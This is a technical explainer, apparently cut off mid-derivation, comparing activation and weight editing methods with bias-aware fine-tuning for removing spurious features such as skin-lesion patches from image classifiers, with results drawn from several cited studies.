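# Editing a trained image classifier or retraining it: two ways to remove a spurious bias

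## Spurious features in image classifiers and how a correction is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. It learns from examples labelled with the right class, but not with the properties of the picture that make that class right. If a property that has no bearing on the answer often appears with a class in the training images, the network can learn it as a sign of that class. Such a property is called a spurious feature. A valid feature is one that does bear on the answer. Developers who find that a network relies on a spurious feature can collect better data and start again, or they can try to correct the existing network by editing its internal activations or training it further.

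The best-known case comes from skin-cancer detection. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes a large archive of skin lesion photographs, many of which show a colourful patch beside the lesion. Most researchers describe the patches as band-aids, though Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, identify them as colour calibration charts. In the copy of the archive that they downloaded, 8,973 of 19,298 benign images had a patch and none of the 2,506 malignant images did, so every image with a patch was benign.

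Networks trained on these pictures learn the rule. Nauta and colleagues tested this directly by cutting patches out of benign photographs, pasting them into 361 malignant test images and comparing the classifier's output before and after. With the patches added, the classifier misdiagnosed significantly more of the cancers as benign.

Ordinary test accuracy does not show whether a classifier relies on a spurious feature. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) trained a network on the 2019 edition of the ISIC data, in which band-aids appear only beside melanocytic nevi (common moles). They held back a tenth of the images for testing and measured an accuracy of 82.15%. But the test images had the same pattern because they came from the same collection, so a network could rely on band-aids without losing accuracy.

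Comparing test images with and without patches does not establish whether a network relies on patches either. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) scored a standard network by AUC, a measure of how well it ranks malignant images above benign ones, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.93 on all test images and 0.87 on those without patches. A second network, trained only on images without patches, had a similar drop, from 0.93 to 0.88, even though it had no patches to learn from. Benign images with patches are probably easier to classify for some other reason as well, and *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) suggests one: they consistently show the lesion at a smaller scale. The pasting experiment is better evidence of reliance because it changes only the patch.

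### Why training favours such features

The skin patches are one of many examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers on the X-ray. Researchers call this shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.

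Standard training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average error over the training images, and it can use any feature that does so. When several features would lower the error, networks tend to learn the one that is easiest to fit. This tendency is known as simplicity bias, for which Delzer and Bender cite 2020 work by Shah and colleagues. For example, a bright, uniform patch is easier to learn than the irregular border of a melanoma. Once the network can classify most of the images correctly from the patch, few errors remain that would lead it to learn the border.

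A synthetic dataset that Delzer and Bender call Squares shows the tendency clearly. Each image contains a small red square on a plain background, and the right class depends only on whether the square is dark or bright. But the brightness of the background also matches the class in 98% of the 800 training images, all but 16. The network classified every training image correctly by memorising the 16 exceptions, then scored 51.1% on new images in which background and class were unrelated, which is about what guessing would give. Because the brightness of the square and the brightness of the background describe an image almost completely, Delzer and Bender could also plot the network's decision for every combination of the two. The predicted class changed with the background and hardly at all with the square.

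A validation set does not reveal that a network relies on a spurious feature, because its images are set aside from the training collection and contain the same spurious correlation in the same proportion. Developers choose among versions of a network by accuracy on these images. The Squares validation set held 200 images, of which four broke the pattern, and the network scored 97.5% on it. A validation set ten times the size, from the same source, would not have revealed the problem either.

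### Extractor, head and concept direction

Many corrections work on a hidden layer of the network rather than on the image, partly because spurious features vary. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes localised artifacts, such as band-aids and rulers, from those without a location, such as the slight shift in colour or brightness that a particular scanner produces. A developer can mask a band-aid, but a colour shift also affects the lesion, so masking the shift would hide the lesion as well.

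To work on a hidden layer, one first splits the network at that layer. The layers up to and including it form the feature extractor $g$, which turns an image $x$ into a list of $m$ numbers, the activation $a = g(x)$. The remaining layers form the head $h$, which turns the activation into class scores, so the whole network is $f(x) = h(g(x))$. Each image becomes a point in an $m$-dimensional space, and that point is the head's only input.

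A concept direction is a vector $v$ in this space that stands for a concept, here the spurious feature. Much of the literature calls it a concept activation vector, or CAV. The basic recipe has three steps:

1. Take images of a single class, some with the feature and some without it, for instance moles with and without a band-aid.
2. Pass them through the extractor and record their activations.
3. Fit a linear classifier that tells the two sets of activations apart. Its boundary is flat, and its weight vector stands perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the side where the feature is present. Scaled to length one, this vector is $v$.

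The product $v \cdot a$ gives a single number for each image, which is higher the further the activation lies towards the band-aid side. Pahde and colleagues rank unlabelled images by this number so that a human annotator can look first at those most likely to contain the artifact.

Using images from only one class reduces, but does not eliminate, the risk that $v$ reflects the disease as well as the band-aid. If the images with band-aids were all benign and those without were all malignant, the linear classifier could separate them by the lesions, and $v$ would reflect both the disease and the band-aid. Pahde and colleagues prefer another estimate of $v$ that is less sensitive to noise in the activations.

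The choice of layer also matters. Anders and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture their band-aid direction responded to. At the fourth layer of the network's convolutional part, the response was diffuse and fell partly on the mole. At the tenth layer, it fell almost exactly on the band-aid. For some simpler artifacts, such as a border that occupies the same pixels in every picture, the earlier layer gave the better direction.

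Finding a concept direction in a layer proves that the layer encodes the feature, but not that the head uses it. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, inserted an artificial microscope lens into skin images and compared a network that had learned the lens as a sign of melanoma with one trained on images without it. The early layers of both networks encoded the lens because it was in the pictures, but the later layers of the second network filtered it out.

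### Clean and biased test sets

The simplest way to measure a correction is to compare the network's results on two test sets. The clean set contains images without the spurious feature, and the biased set contains images that all have it, whatever their class. Because the feature no longer distinguishes the classes in the biased set, a network that relies on it will assign too many images to the class it associates with the feature.

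Anders and colleagues tried a version of this on handwritten digits. They coloured a fifth of the training images of one digit, trained a network, and did the same for other digits and colours. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy on an ordinary test set. When every digit in the test set had the colour, some fell to about 10%, the score a network would get by giving the same answer for every image. Others lost only a little. Networks trained with the same proportion of biased images can therefore rely on the colour to very different degrees, and a correction has little to fix in those that barely use it.

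A good correction raises accuracy on the biased set and leaves accuracy on the clean set unchanged. If accuracy on the clean set falls, the correction has also removed valid information. Accuracy on the ordinary test set is a poor measure of success because the spurious feature helps the classifier there. Anders and colleagues point out that a successful correction should be expected to lower ordinary test accuracy, and that this figure alone can't distinguish it from a correction that merely confused the network.

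Researchers usually have to create the biased set themselves, because the data that caused the bias lack the images that would reveal it. They can paste in watermarks and skin patches. For features that are hard to paste in, they can add the concept direction $v$ to the hidden activations instead. When Anders and colleagues did this with the band-aid direction at the tenth layer, the network's average probability for the true class fell from 0.97 to 0.11, while the probability of "mole" rose from 0.51 to 0.94.

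The effect is large, but it is a response to $v$, which may not represent a band-aid faithfully. The substitute also favours any correction that removes the same $v$ the tester added. Anders and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also used heatmaps to check that their direction picked out real band-aids.

### Accuracy by group

Some spurious features have no natural "absent" state. Delzer and Bender use microscope images of tissue, either healthy or containing breast cancer metastases, from two hospitals. One hospital's images are pinkish and the other's are more purple, and neither colour counts as the feature being absent. In such cases it is better to compute accuracy by group, where a group is all the images that share both a class and the presence or absence of the feature (or, for the hospital images, a colour). Two classes give four groups. Average group accuracy is the mean of the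 four accuracies, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest.

The table shows an invented validation set of 200 images with the same proportions as Squares, and a classifier that uses only the spurious feature.

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, feature absent | 98 | 98 | 100% |
| Class A, feature present | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Class B, feature absent | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Class B, feature present | 98 | 98 | 100% |
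| All images together | 200 | 196 | 98% |
| Mean of the four groups | | | 50% |

The real Squares network's results were almost the same as those in the table. Delzer and Bender report 97.5% ordinary accuracy on the validation set, 49.7% average group accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy, which is what the table would show with one more mistake in a large group.

Delzer and Bender repeated the exercise with photographs of celebrities, where the class was blond or not blond and the spurious feature was gender. The training groups had the same proportions as before, but the network did far better on test images, with an average group accuracy of 72.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 38.2%. They attribute this to the complexity of gender as a visual feature, in line with simplicity bias. That is plausible, but the valid feature, hair colour, is also fairly easy to learn, and the comparison cannot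 separate the two explanations.

Group accuracies also have weaknesses. Someone must label every test image for the spurious feature. The average across groups gives a group of two images the same weight as a group of 98, so in a validation set like the one above, changing a single prediction in a small group moves the average by 12.5 percentage points. The average can also rise while the worst group's accuracy falls. One correction that Delzer and Bender applied to the blond-hair network raised the average from 72.7% to 73.1% but lowered the worst group's accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%.

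A group may also have no images. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* lists only three of the four possible groups for the ISIC images: benign with a patch, benign without one, and malignant without one. Standard training did worst on benign images without a patch. There are no malignant images with a patch, the group in which a classifier's reliance on the patch could lead to a death.

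### The TCAV score

Accuracy records whether the answers are right. The TCAV score (short for "testing with concept activation vectors") is an attempt to measure more directly whether the head responds to the feature. It starts from a sensitivity for each image, the slope of a class score along the concept direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla_a h_k(a) \cdot v, \qquad a = g(x)$$

Here $h_k$ is the score of the class that the spurious feature favours. If $S(x)$ is positive, a small step along $v$ raises that score. The TCAV score is the share of biased images for which this happens:

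$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of biased images with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of biased images}}$$

A score of 1 means a step towards the feature raises the class score for every image, and a score of 0 means it never does. In studies of bias correction, a score of 0.5 means the feature has no systematic effect, so a correction should bring the score closer to 0.5.

The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the slopes, not their size. If a correction shrinks every slope to a hundredth of its original size without changing any sign, the network barely responds to the feature, but the TCAV score stays the same. The score can also be 0.5 when the feature strongly raises the class score for half the images and strongly lowers it for the other half, so the network looks corrected although it still responds to the feature.

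Any fault in $v$ also affects the score. Rane and colleagues found that importance scores based on concept directions stayed high for the microscope lens even in the network trained on images without it. A TCAV score is best used to supplement accuracies on biased images.

### Whether stopping is enough

A classifier's prediction strategy is the set of features it uses to predict a class and the weight it gives each. A correction can remove a spurious feature from that strategy and leave the rest unchanged, or it can make the network give more weight to valid features. Anders and colleagues make this distinction among their own methods. Their projection edit resets the activation along $v$ to a fixed value and changes no weights, and they describe it as suppressing the artifact, in contrast to true unlearning. They do not expect it to make the network generalise better, but they claim it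 gives a fairer estimate of how well the network performs without the artifact's help.

Arguably, suppressing the spurious feature is often enough. A band-aid in the ISIC images always appears next to a mole, which has visible signs of its own, so a network that has learned both can use the mole instead. The Squares network had almost nothing else to use, because its decisions hardly depended on the square. The dispute is over which of these two networks a biased classifier usually resembles, and so whether it is enough to stop it using the spurious feature or whether it must also be trained to use something else.

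## The case for editing: removing a concept direction without training

The first argument for editing a network is that it avoids another training run. Suppose a developer learns that a skin-lesion classifier uses band-aids to make its predictions. Deleting the affected photographs and retraining would discard almost half of the benign images in the archive that Nauta and colleagues downloaded, along with the valid information in them. Fine-tuning keeps the images, but the developer still needs the images and their labels, as well as the hardware and time to train again. To edit the network instead, the developer collects some examples of the feature, computes a concept direction from them and changes what one layer passes on to the next.

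In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) learned each concept from only 50 pairs of images. In nearly all their experiments, these images came from a different dataset than the one used for the classification task. Once the concepts were learned, the edit needed no images. This helps a developer who has a network but not the patient records used to train it.

Edits are also quick to repeat, which helps because developers seldom find every artifact at once. Anders and colleagues tested a fine-tuning method alongside their edit. For each artifact they found in ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, fine-tuning took ten passes through the training images of 100 classes. They warn that this becomes tedious when developers remove artifacts one after another. Their edit only requires fitting one linear classifier and computing one average per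 artifact.

### Resetting one direction

The standard example of a projection edit is P-ClArC, short for "projective class artifact compensation", which Anders and colleagues introduced in 2020. It has three steps:

1. Choose a layer and compute the concept direction $v$ from images of the affected class.
2. Average the activations of the images without the feature. Call this average $z$.
3. Insert a new step directly after the chosen layer, between the extractor $g$ and the head $h$. It replaces every activation $a$ with

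$$a' = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $vv^\top a$ is the part of the activation that lies along $v$. The first term removes that part, and the second puts the corresponding part of $z$ in its place. The same formula is easier to read as

$$a' = a - (v \cdot a - v \cdot z)\,v$$

The number $v \cdot z$ is the anchor value. Every image, whatever its class, ends up with this value along $v$ and keeps its own values in all directions perpendicular to $v$.

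For example, suppose a layer has two numbers, the direction is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the average is $z = (3, 4)$. The anchor value is then $v \cdot z = 5$. If an image with a band-aid has the activation $a = (5, 10)$, then $v \cdot a = 11$, which is 6 above the anchor value. The edit subtracts $6v$ from $a$ to give $a' = (1.4, 5.2)$, so that $v \cdot a' = 5$. The edit would not change an activation that already had the value 5 along $v$.

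The edited network is $f'(x) = h(a')$, and the weights in $g$ and $h$ are unchanged. Removing the extra step restores the original network exactly, so a hospital could switch the edit on for a trial and off afterwards.

The edit also guarantees that the head's output cannot depend on $v \cdot a$, however complicated the head is, because $v \cdot a'$ is the same for every image. Training can't easily provide this guarantee, but the guarantee covers only as much of the band-aid as $v$ captures.

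If the head is a single linear layer, with the score $w \cdot a + b$ for a class, it is possible to write out exactly what changes:

$$w \cdot a' + b = \big(w - (w \cdot v)\,v\big) \cdot a + (w \cdot v)(v \cdot z) + b$$

The new score uses the old weights minus their component along $v$, plus a constant. The constant depends on the anchor value $z$, so the choice of $z$ can shift the boundary between two classes without changing the weights.

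When a developer repeats the edit for a second artifact, resetting the second direction moves the activation along the first again if the two directions are not perpendicular. The developer can avoid this by resetting both directions in one step.

### Why one affected class needs no training

Anders and colleagues designed P-ClArC for artifacts that occur in only one class, and the reason for skipping training depends on this. If $v$ represents only the artifact, images without the artifact, including all those of the other classes, should have about the same value along $v$, close to the anchor value, so the edit hardly changes their activations. Anders and colleagues call it a strong assumption that $v$ represents only the artifact, because it requires every other concept to lie in the directions perpendicular to $v$.

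After the edit, an image of a mole with a band-aid should produce an activation similar to that of the same mole without one. The network was trained on thousands of images of moles without band-aids, so its head can already classify such activations. On this view, the network needs no further training.

The argument does not cover backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small grey square, to images of many classes and relabels them all as one class. The trigger is then the only evidence for the label, whereas an accidental artifact appears beside a real example of its class.

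Anders and colleagues compared the two cases on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one version they put a grey patch on a quarter of the airplanes. In the other, the backdoored version, they put it on a tenth of all images and relabelled those as airplanes. They then applied a method that looks for outliers among a class's activations. It detected the backdoored images perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but did no better than chance on the real airplanes with a patch.

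This fits the claim that the network still treats an airplane with a patch mostly as an airplane, but the test is modest because the networks classified fewer than half of the clean validation images correctly. It also means that this kind of artifact is not obvious. Anders and colleagues had to cluster heatmaps of the network's decisions and inspect the clusters by eye, and editing does not remove the need for that work.

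The argument is weaker when the feature occurs in several classes. In Adience, a collection of face photographs, for example, shirt collars are common on men and rare on women. Anders and colleagues trained a network to classify the faces by gender, computed a collar direction from photographs of men only and reset it at the tenth layer of the network's convolutional part. After the edit, the network correctly classified 8.4% of the men and 3.1% of the women it had previously misclassified, but it misclassified 0.4% of the men and 0.9% of the women it had previously classified correctly.

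The network was right about 94% of the time before the edit, so the small percentages applied to far more people, and overall accuracy fell. Some loss is expected on an ordinary test set, where collars do help classification. But the direction also fitted women's faces less well than men's, which Anders and colleagues attribute to computing it from a single class.

### What the early tests of P-ClArC found

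The first controlled test used coloured handwritten digits like those described earlier. Anders and colleagues removed one colour direction at a time, either at the input or after the first convolutional layer, and tested the network on digits of every class, with none, half or all of the images in that colour.

On the coloured test images, the edited network was more accurate than the original, and its advantage grew with the share of coloured images. It still lost some accuracy as that share rose, and the results varied widely between colours. Anders and colleagues suggest that a direction computed from one digit may not fit the others. When they repeated the test with random directions in place of $v$, accuracy fell well below that of the unedited network, so the benefit came from removing $v$ in particular.

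For natural images, they usually had to simulate the artifact by adding $v$ to the activations, the circular method described in the previous section. The skin-lesion results show that such a test can prove little. At the fourth layer, adding the band-aid direction lowered the average probability of the true class from 0.97 to 0.30, and the edit brought it back to 0.96. But the edit also raised the probability from 0.38 to 0.83 at the input layer, where the computed direction did not meaningfully represent band-aids.

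The results on unaltered images are more informative. Anders and colleagues compared the scores of the original and edited networks on normal validation images for two ImageNet artifacts, the lid of a laptop and the mannequin heads in pictures of stoles. After the scores were rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, the averages differed by at most 0.03. This supports the claim that a well-chosen edit has little effect on the scores of other images.

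The paper acknowledges a limit of the method, which is that the model "never has a chance to adapt its weights". Because no training follows the edit, the network can't learn to rely more on a feature that previously played only a supporting part. Heatmaps did show the mole gaining importance once the edit had removed the band-aid concept, but the network had learned nothing new about moles.

### Rewriting a rule and blocking a contribution

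Instead of deleting a concept, an edit can map it onto another, as Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues do in their 2021 conference paper, *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*. Their main example is a classifier that fails on vehicles in snow. They want the network to process a snowy road as if it were an ordinary road.

The method treats a layer as a kind of lookup table. At each position in the image, the layer receives a pattern $k$, called a key, and produces an output $y$, called a value. The developer takes a photograph with a road in it, marks the road and makes a copy with snow texture pasted over it. The keys come from the snowy copy just before the chosen layer, and the values from the original just after it. The edit then looks for a small change to the layer's weights $W$ that makes the snowy keys produce the ordinary values:

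$$\min_{\Lambda} \sum_{(i,j)} \left\lVert y_{ij} - \ell(k_{ij}; W') \right\rVert, \qquad W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^\top$$

The sum runs over the marked positions, and $\ell$ is the function the layer computes. The vector $d$ is the main direction the snowy keys share, and the matrix $C$ summarises how keys vary in general. The vector $\Lambda$ is the only unknown. This form limits the change to inputs that resemble snowy road and disturbs other inputs as little as possible.

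Unlike P-ClArC, this edit changes the network's weights. It also replaces what it removes, leaving the classifier's prediction strategy unchanged. If the classifier uses the road as a cue for recognising a car, it can keep doing so, because it now detects road where it used to detect snow.

Santurkar and colleagues made the edit with a single altered photograph of a police van and tested it on real photographs of vehicles in snow. Accuracy rose for several classes, including some not used in the edit. Fine-tuning on the same photograph did not help. The side effects were small. Accuracy on the 246 ImageNet test images that contained snow fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three images.

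The method was also tested on a spurious feature. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, will classify a teapot with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod. Editing the model to treat the written word like a blank surface corrected every such error in the test, which had only six images. Fine-tuning the later layers could also fix many of the errors, but it needed carefully chosen settings and caused new mistakes. For instance, the network could learn to associate the word "iPod" with the class of the one training photograph.

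The comparison is fair for a developer who has only one example. It does not measure how well the two methods work when hundreds are available, the situation fine-tuning is meant for.

SpuFix, which Yannic Neuhaus and colleagues introduced in 2023 for ImageNet classifiers, works on the score of one class at a time. In the last layer, a class score is a weighted sum of activations. A principal component analysis finds the main patterns in which the terms of this sum vary across the training images of the class, and splits the score into a constant plus one contribution $\alpha_l(x)$ from each pattern. A person looks at the images with the largest contributions and marks the patterns that are spurious, such as bird feeders for the class "hummingbird". SpuFix then subtracts the contributions of the marked patterns, but only where they are positive:

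$$h_k'(a) = h_k(a) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\big(\alpha_l(x),\, 0\big)$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of spurious patterns for class $k$. A bird feeder can no longer raise the hummingbird score, while P-ClArC would reset the feeder direction for every image and every class. The one-sided rule leaves negative contributions unchanged, which protects images without the feature. But it also leaves part of the bias in place, because contributions are measured against the class average and a hummingbird without a feeder may still score lower for lacking one.

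### Pruning a concept from a bottleneck

Yuksekgonul and colleagues first convert the network into a form that is easier to edit. They start from a pretrained extractor and a library of concept directions, for example 170 directions for objects, settings and textures. For each image and concept, they compute how far the activation extends in that concept's direction. They then train a new linear layer to predict the class from these numbers alone. In this concept bottleneck, one can read from the weights how much the concept "dog" counts towards the class "table".

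Pruning sets one such weight to zero. This edit is narrower than a projection edit, because "dog" stops counting towards "table" but can still count towards every other class. However, the network must first be converted, which requires training the new layer on labelled images and can lower accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute to a concept library too coarse for the classes. On a skin-lesion dataset, eight medical concepts were enough to keep the AUC at 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network.

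A second version of the model adds a residual part to recover lost accuracy. This linear layer receives the full activation and corrects the predictions made from the concepts. It brought CIFAR-100 accuracy back to 68.0%.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the edit on ten scenarios from MetaShift, a dataset for studying changes between training and test images. In one scenario, every training image of a table also shows a dog, and the test images show tables without dogs. The person editing the model knows which concept is spurious and prunes it. They also fine-tuned the model on images from the target domain, meaning images like those in the test, as an upper bound. The table gives the average accuracy over the ten scenarios.

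| | Concepts only | Concepts plus residual part |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| Concept pruned | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Concept pruned, other weights rescaled | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the target domain | 85.9% | 86.1% |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that their edit recovers almost half of the gain from fine-tuning. That is true of pruning with rescaling, which gained 9.4 points, compared with 20.3 for fine-tuning. Pruning alone gained about a seventh as much as fine-tuning, and even that gain is a little uncertain because each average has a standard error of two to three points.

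Rescaling restores the total weight a class had before the edit. Suppose the positive weights for "table" are 3 for dog, 2 for wood and 1 for drawer. Pruning dog leaves 3 of the original 6, so rescaling doubles the other two weights. Without this step, a class that loses a large weight may be at a disadvantage against the other classes. In the MetaShift test, about two thirds of the improvement came from increasing the weights of the remaining concepts, which a projection edit does not do. But rescaling keeps those weights in their old proportions, so it cannot correct them if drawers should count for more than wood.

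The version with a residual part gained less, between a quarter and a third of what fine-tuning achieved. Yuksekgonul and colleagues explain that the residual layer still receives the full activation, which may still contain information about the dog. That information can therefore affect the answer even after pruning. The same can happen with any edit that removes a feature from only part of a network.

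A second experiment tested whether people can choose the right concepts without knowing the bias. Thirty volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, edited models for nine scenarios. They saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class, but no accuracy figures, and decided which to prune. On average they pruned 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per scenario.

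The volunteers' edits raised average accuracy on the affected class from 62.0% to 71.9%, and every volunteer's edits helped on average. Fine-tuning on the target domain reached 82.4%, while pruning the same number of concepts at random lowered accuracy to 60.4%. The version with a residual part gained almost as much, 9.4 points, so leftover information does not always do much damage.

This is probably the best evidence for the proponents' claim about speed. With half a minute of a person's attention, editing achieved about half as much as fine-tuning, which used images from the target domain that developers often lack. The figures cover only the affected class, so they do not show whether the edits reduced accuracy on other classes.

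### A 2026 edit of CLIP

The methods so far date from 2020 to 2023. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, March 2026) describes an edit made directly to the weights of CLIP, using a version trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images. CLIP places images and texts in the same space, so it can classify a picture by finding the nearest of several short texts that name the classes. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training examples for the task.

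CLIP's image encoder contains attention heads, small units that each collect information from parts of the picture and add it to a running summary. What a head can add depends on a weight matrix $W$. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, p_i\, q_i^\top$$

Each part detects one direction $p_i$ in its input and writes another direction $q_i$ to the summary with strength $\sigma_i$. The last four layers of the model have 4,096 such parts. Gentile and colleagues match each written direction to a few words from a large dictionary, so one part might stand for shades of red and another for winter scenes. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how closely the words relate to backgrounds or locations. If the rating is 3 or higher, the edit sets that part's strength to zero.

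They tested this on Waterbirds, which places photographed birds on backgrounds that often do not match their habitat. Overall accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7%, and worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of parts at random lowered worst-group accuracy to 45.1%. An older, cruder method that switches off whole attention heads achieved most of the gain, reaching 68.0%, which is 2.6 points below the finer selection.

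The edit required no labelled images and no training. Gentile and colleagues call the method data-free, which is nearly right, though it does use the average position of a large set of web images to align pictures with words. The developer has to name the bias in advance, here "background", and the edit applies to everything the model does afterwards, so the edited model would be worse at sorting photographs by location.

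The same tool was much less effective against violent and sexual content, which is a broad concept. Gentile and colleagues edited CLIP so that a search would return safe results even for an unsafe query. The edit raised the share of unsafe text queries that returned the right safe picture in the top ten from 29.3% to 29.5%, and the corresponding share for unsafe picture queries from 38.9% to 40.4%. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for the purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%, although it started from a different version of CLIP.

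Sparse autoencoders offer another way to find directions for editing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. An editor can then weaken or switch off individual features. Gentile and colleagues chose not to use sparse autoencoders, partly because they need training on a large set of images. They also cite earlier findings that autoencoders trained on similar data can learn entirely different dictionaries, and that a feature sometimes stays inactive on images where it should respond. Switching off such a feature would have no effect on those images.

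### Why broad pretraining helps

Waterbirds with zero-shot CLIP is a favourable case for editing. The model never trained on the Waterbirds images, so it has not fitted their particular pairing of birds and backgrounds. Its tendency to use the background comes from web images, where ducks usually appear on water but also appear in parks, kitchens and drawings. To distinguish captions across billions of pictures, the model also had to learn a great deal about birds themselves. After the edit removes the background information, the head still receives useful information about beaks and plumage, and the texts that name the classes determine which features it uses.

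The Squares network, which had learned little besides the background, is the opposite case.

Gentile and colleagues provide some evidence that broadly pretrained models already have the features needed for new tasks. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on flowers, pets and bird species, and compared the singular vectors of the attention heads in the last four layers before and after. The vectors hardly changed, and the small changes mostly related to the new task, with plant concepts for the flower dataset and dog breeds for the pets. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly reweights features the model already has.

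The finding applies to one family of models and the layers trained in the study, and it provides little evidence about a small network trained only on biased images. It also strengthens the case for training. If the right features are already present and only their weights are wrong, the network has little to learn during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can set each weight from data, while the edits described here can only delete a feature, replace it or scale the others.

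## The case for fine-tuning with a bias-aware loss

More training on the same images does not remove a spurious feature, because the feature still helps to classify those images. A bias-aware loss changes this by adding a term that grows when the network uses the feature. Training then lowers a sum:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{bias}}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, usually cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the right class a low probability. $L_{\text{bias}}$ is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

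Proponents argue that fine-tuning, unlike an edit, can teach a network to replace a spurious feature with others. A network that recognises moles by their band-aids has few training errors left to learn from. When the penalty suppresses the band-aid, the errors return, and the task loss adjusts the weights until other features correct them. The penalty continues throughout, which keeps the band-aid from regaining its influence. A projection edit can also bring errors back, but no training follows to correct them.

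### Penalising gradients inside a mask

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a penalty that later work often uses as a baseline under the name RRR. It is based on the input gradient, which measures how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The developer marks the pixels that should not matter, and the loss penalises the gradient there:

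$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if image $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives that class. In the second term, $x_{nd}$ is the value of pixel $d$ in image $n$, and $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the pixel lies inside the mask and 0 otherwise. The third term is standard and keeps the weights $\theta_i$ small. An image without a mask adds nothing to the second term, so the developer does not have to mark every image.

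Ross and colleagues chose to penalize use of the marked pixels rather than delete them because human annotations are imprecise. With a penalty, the network can still use a pixel marked by mistake if doing so lowers the task loss by more than it raises the penalty. The same reasoning is an argument against a projection edit, which removes everything along $v$, including any valid signal.

Ross and colleagues' clearest evidence that a penalty can change a prediction strategy comes from a synthetic dataset of five-by-five-pixel images. In one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ in colour. In the other class, neither is true. Either rule is enough to classify every image, but ordinary training consistently led networks to use the corners. When the researchers masked the corners to penalize their use, the network learned the top-row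 rule instead. With weaker penalties or fewer masks, it used a mixture of the two. The switch took about 1,000 masked images, 5% of the dataset, or only 50 if every training batch included some of them.

However, penalising the corners lowered accuracy when training images were scarce. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn, because three different colours chosen from four can appear in 24 arrangements, while four corners can match in only four ways. If the valid feature is harder to learn, penalising the easier one helps only when there is enough data to learn the valid one.

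A second test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network scored 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same design on ordinary digits. Masking the squares restored accuracy to the ordinary level.

In both tests, Ross and colleagues trained small networks from scratch with the penalty, so every layer could adapt. This is easier than correcting a trained network whose layers already encode the spurious feature.

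They also proposed a procedure for cases where nobody knows which feature is spurious. It trains a network, masks the pixels with the largest gradients, trains another network under that mask, and repeats. An expert then chooses among the resulting networks. On the five-by-five images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third could use neither and did no better than guessing. On the digits, one repetition was enough to recover ordinary accuracy, but by the last repetition some networks had started to use the grey squares again.

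### Biases that cover the whole image

RRR requires a mask for the spurious feature. Drawing masks by hand is slow. Pahde and colleagues partly automate it by mapping where a concept direction responds in the image and turning the map into a mask. This works for band-aids and rulers, but the mask for a change in brightness covers the whole image, so the penalty also applies to the valid features.

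Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues tested RRR on such a bias in *From Hope to Safety* (2023). They trained networks to estimate a child's age group from hand X-rays, and brightened a fifth of the training images in one group. With masks covering the whole image, RRR left accuracy on brightened X-rays at 49.8% for VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network. It raised the accuracy of two other networks, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, by 1.6 and 5.3 percentage points. Heatmaps showed the networks attending to arbitrary parts of the image.

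The squares in the RRR formula offer one explanation. Suppose that brightening the whole image by one unit changes the output by $S$, and that this effect is spread evenly over $D$ pixels. Each pixel then has a gradient of $S/D$, and the penalty is

$$D \cdot \left(\frac{S}{D}\right)^2 = \frac{S^2}{D}$$

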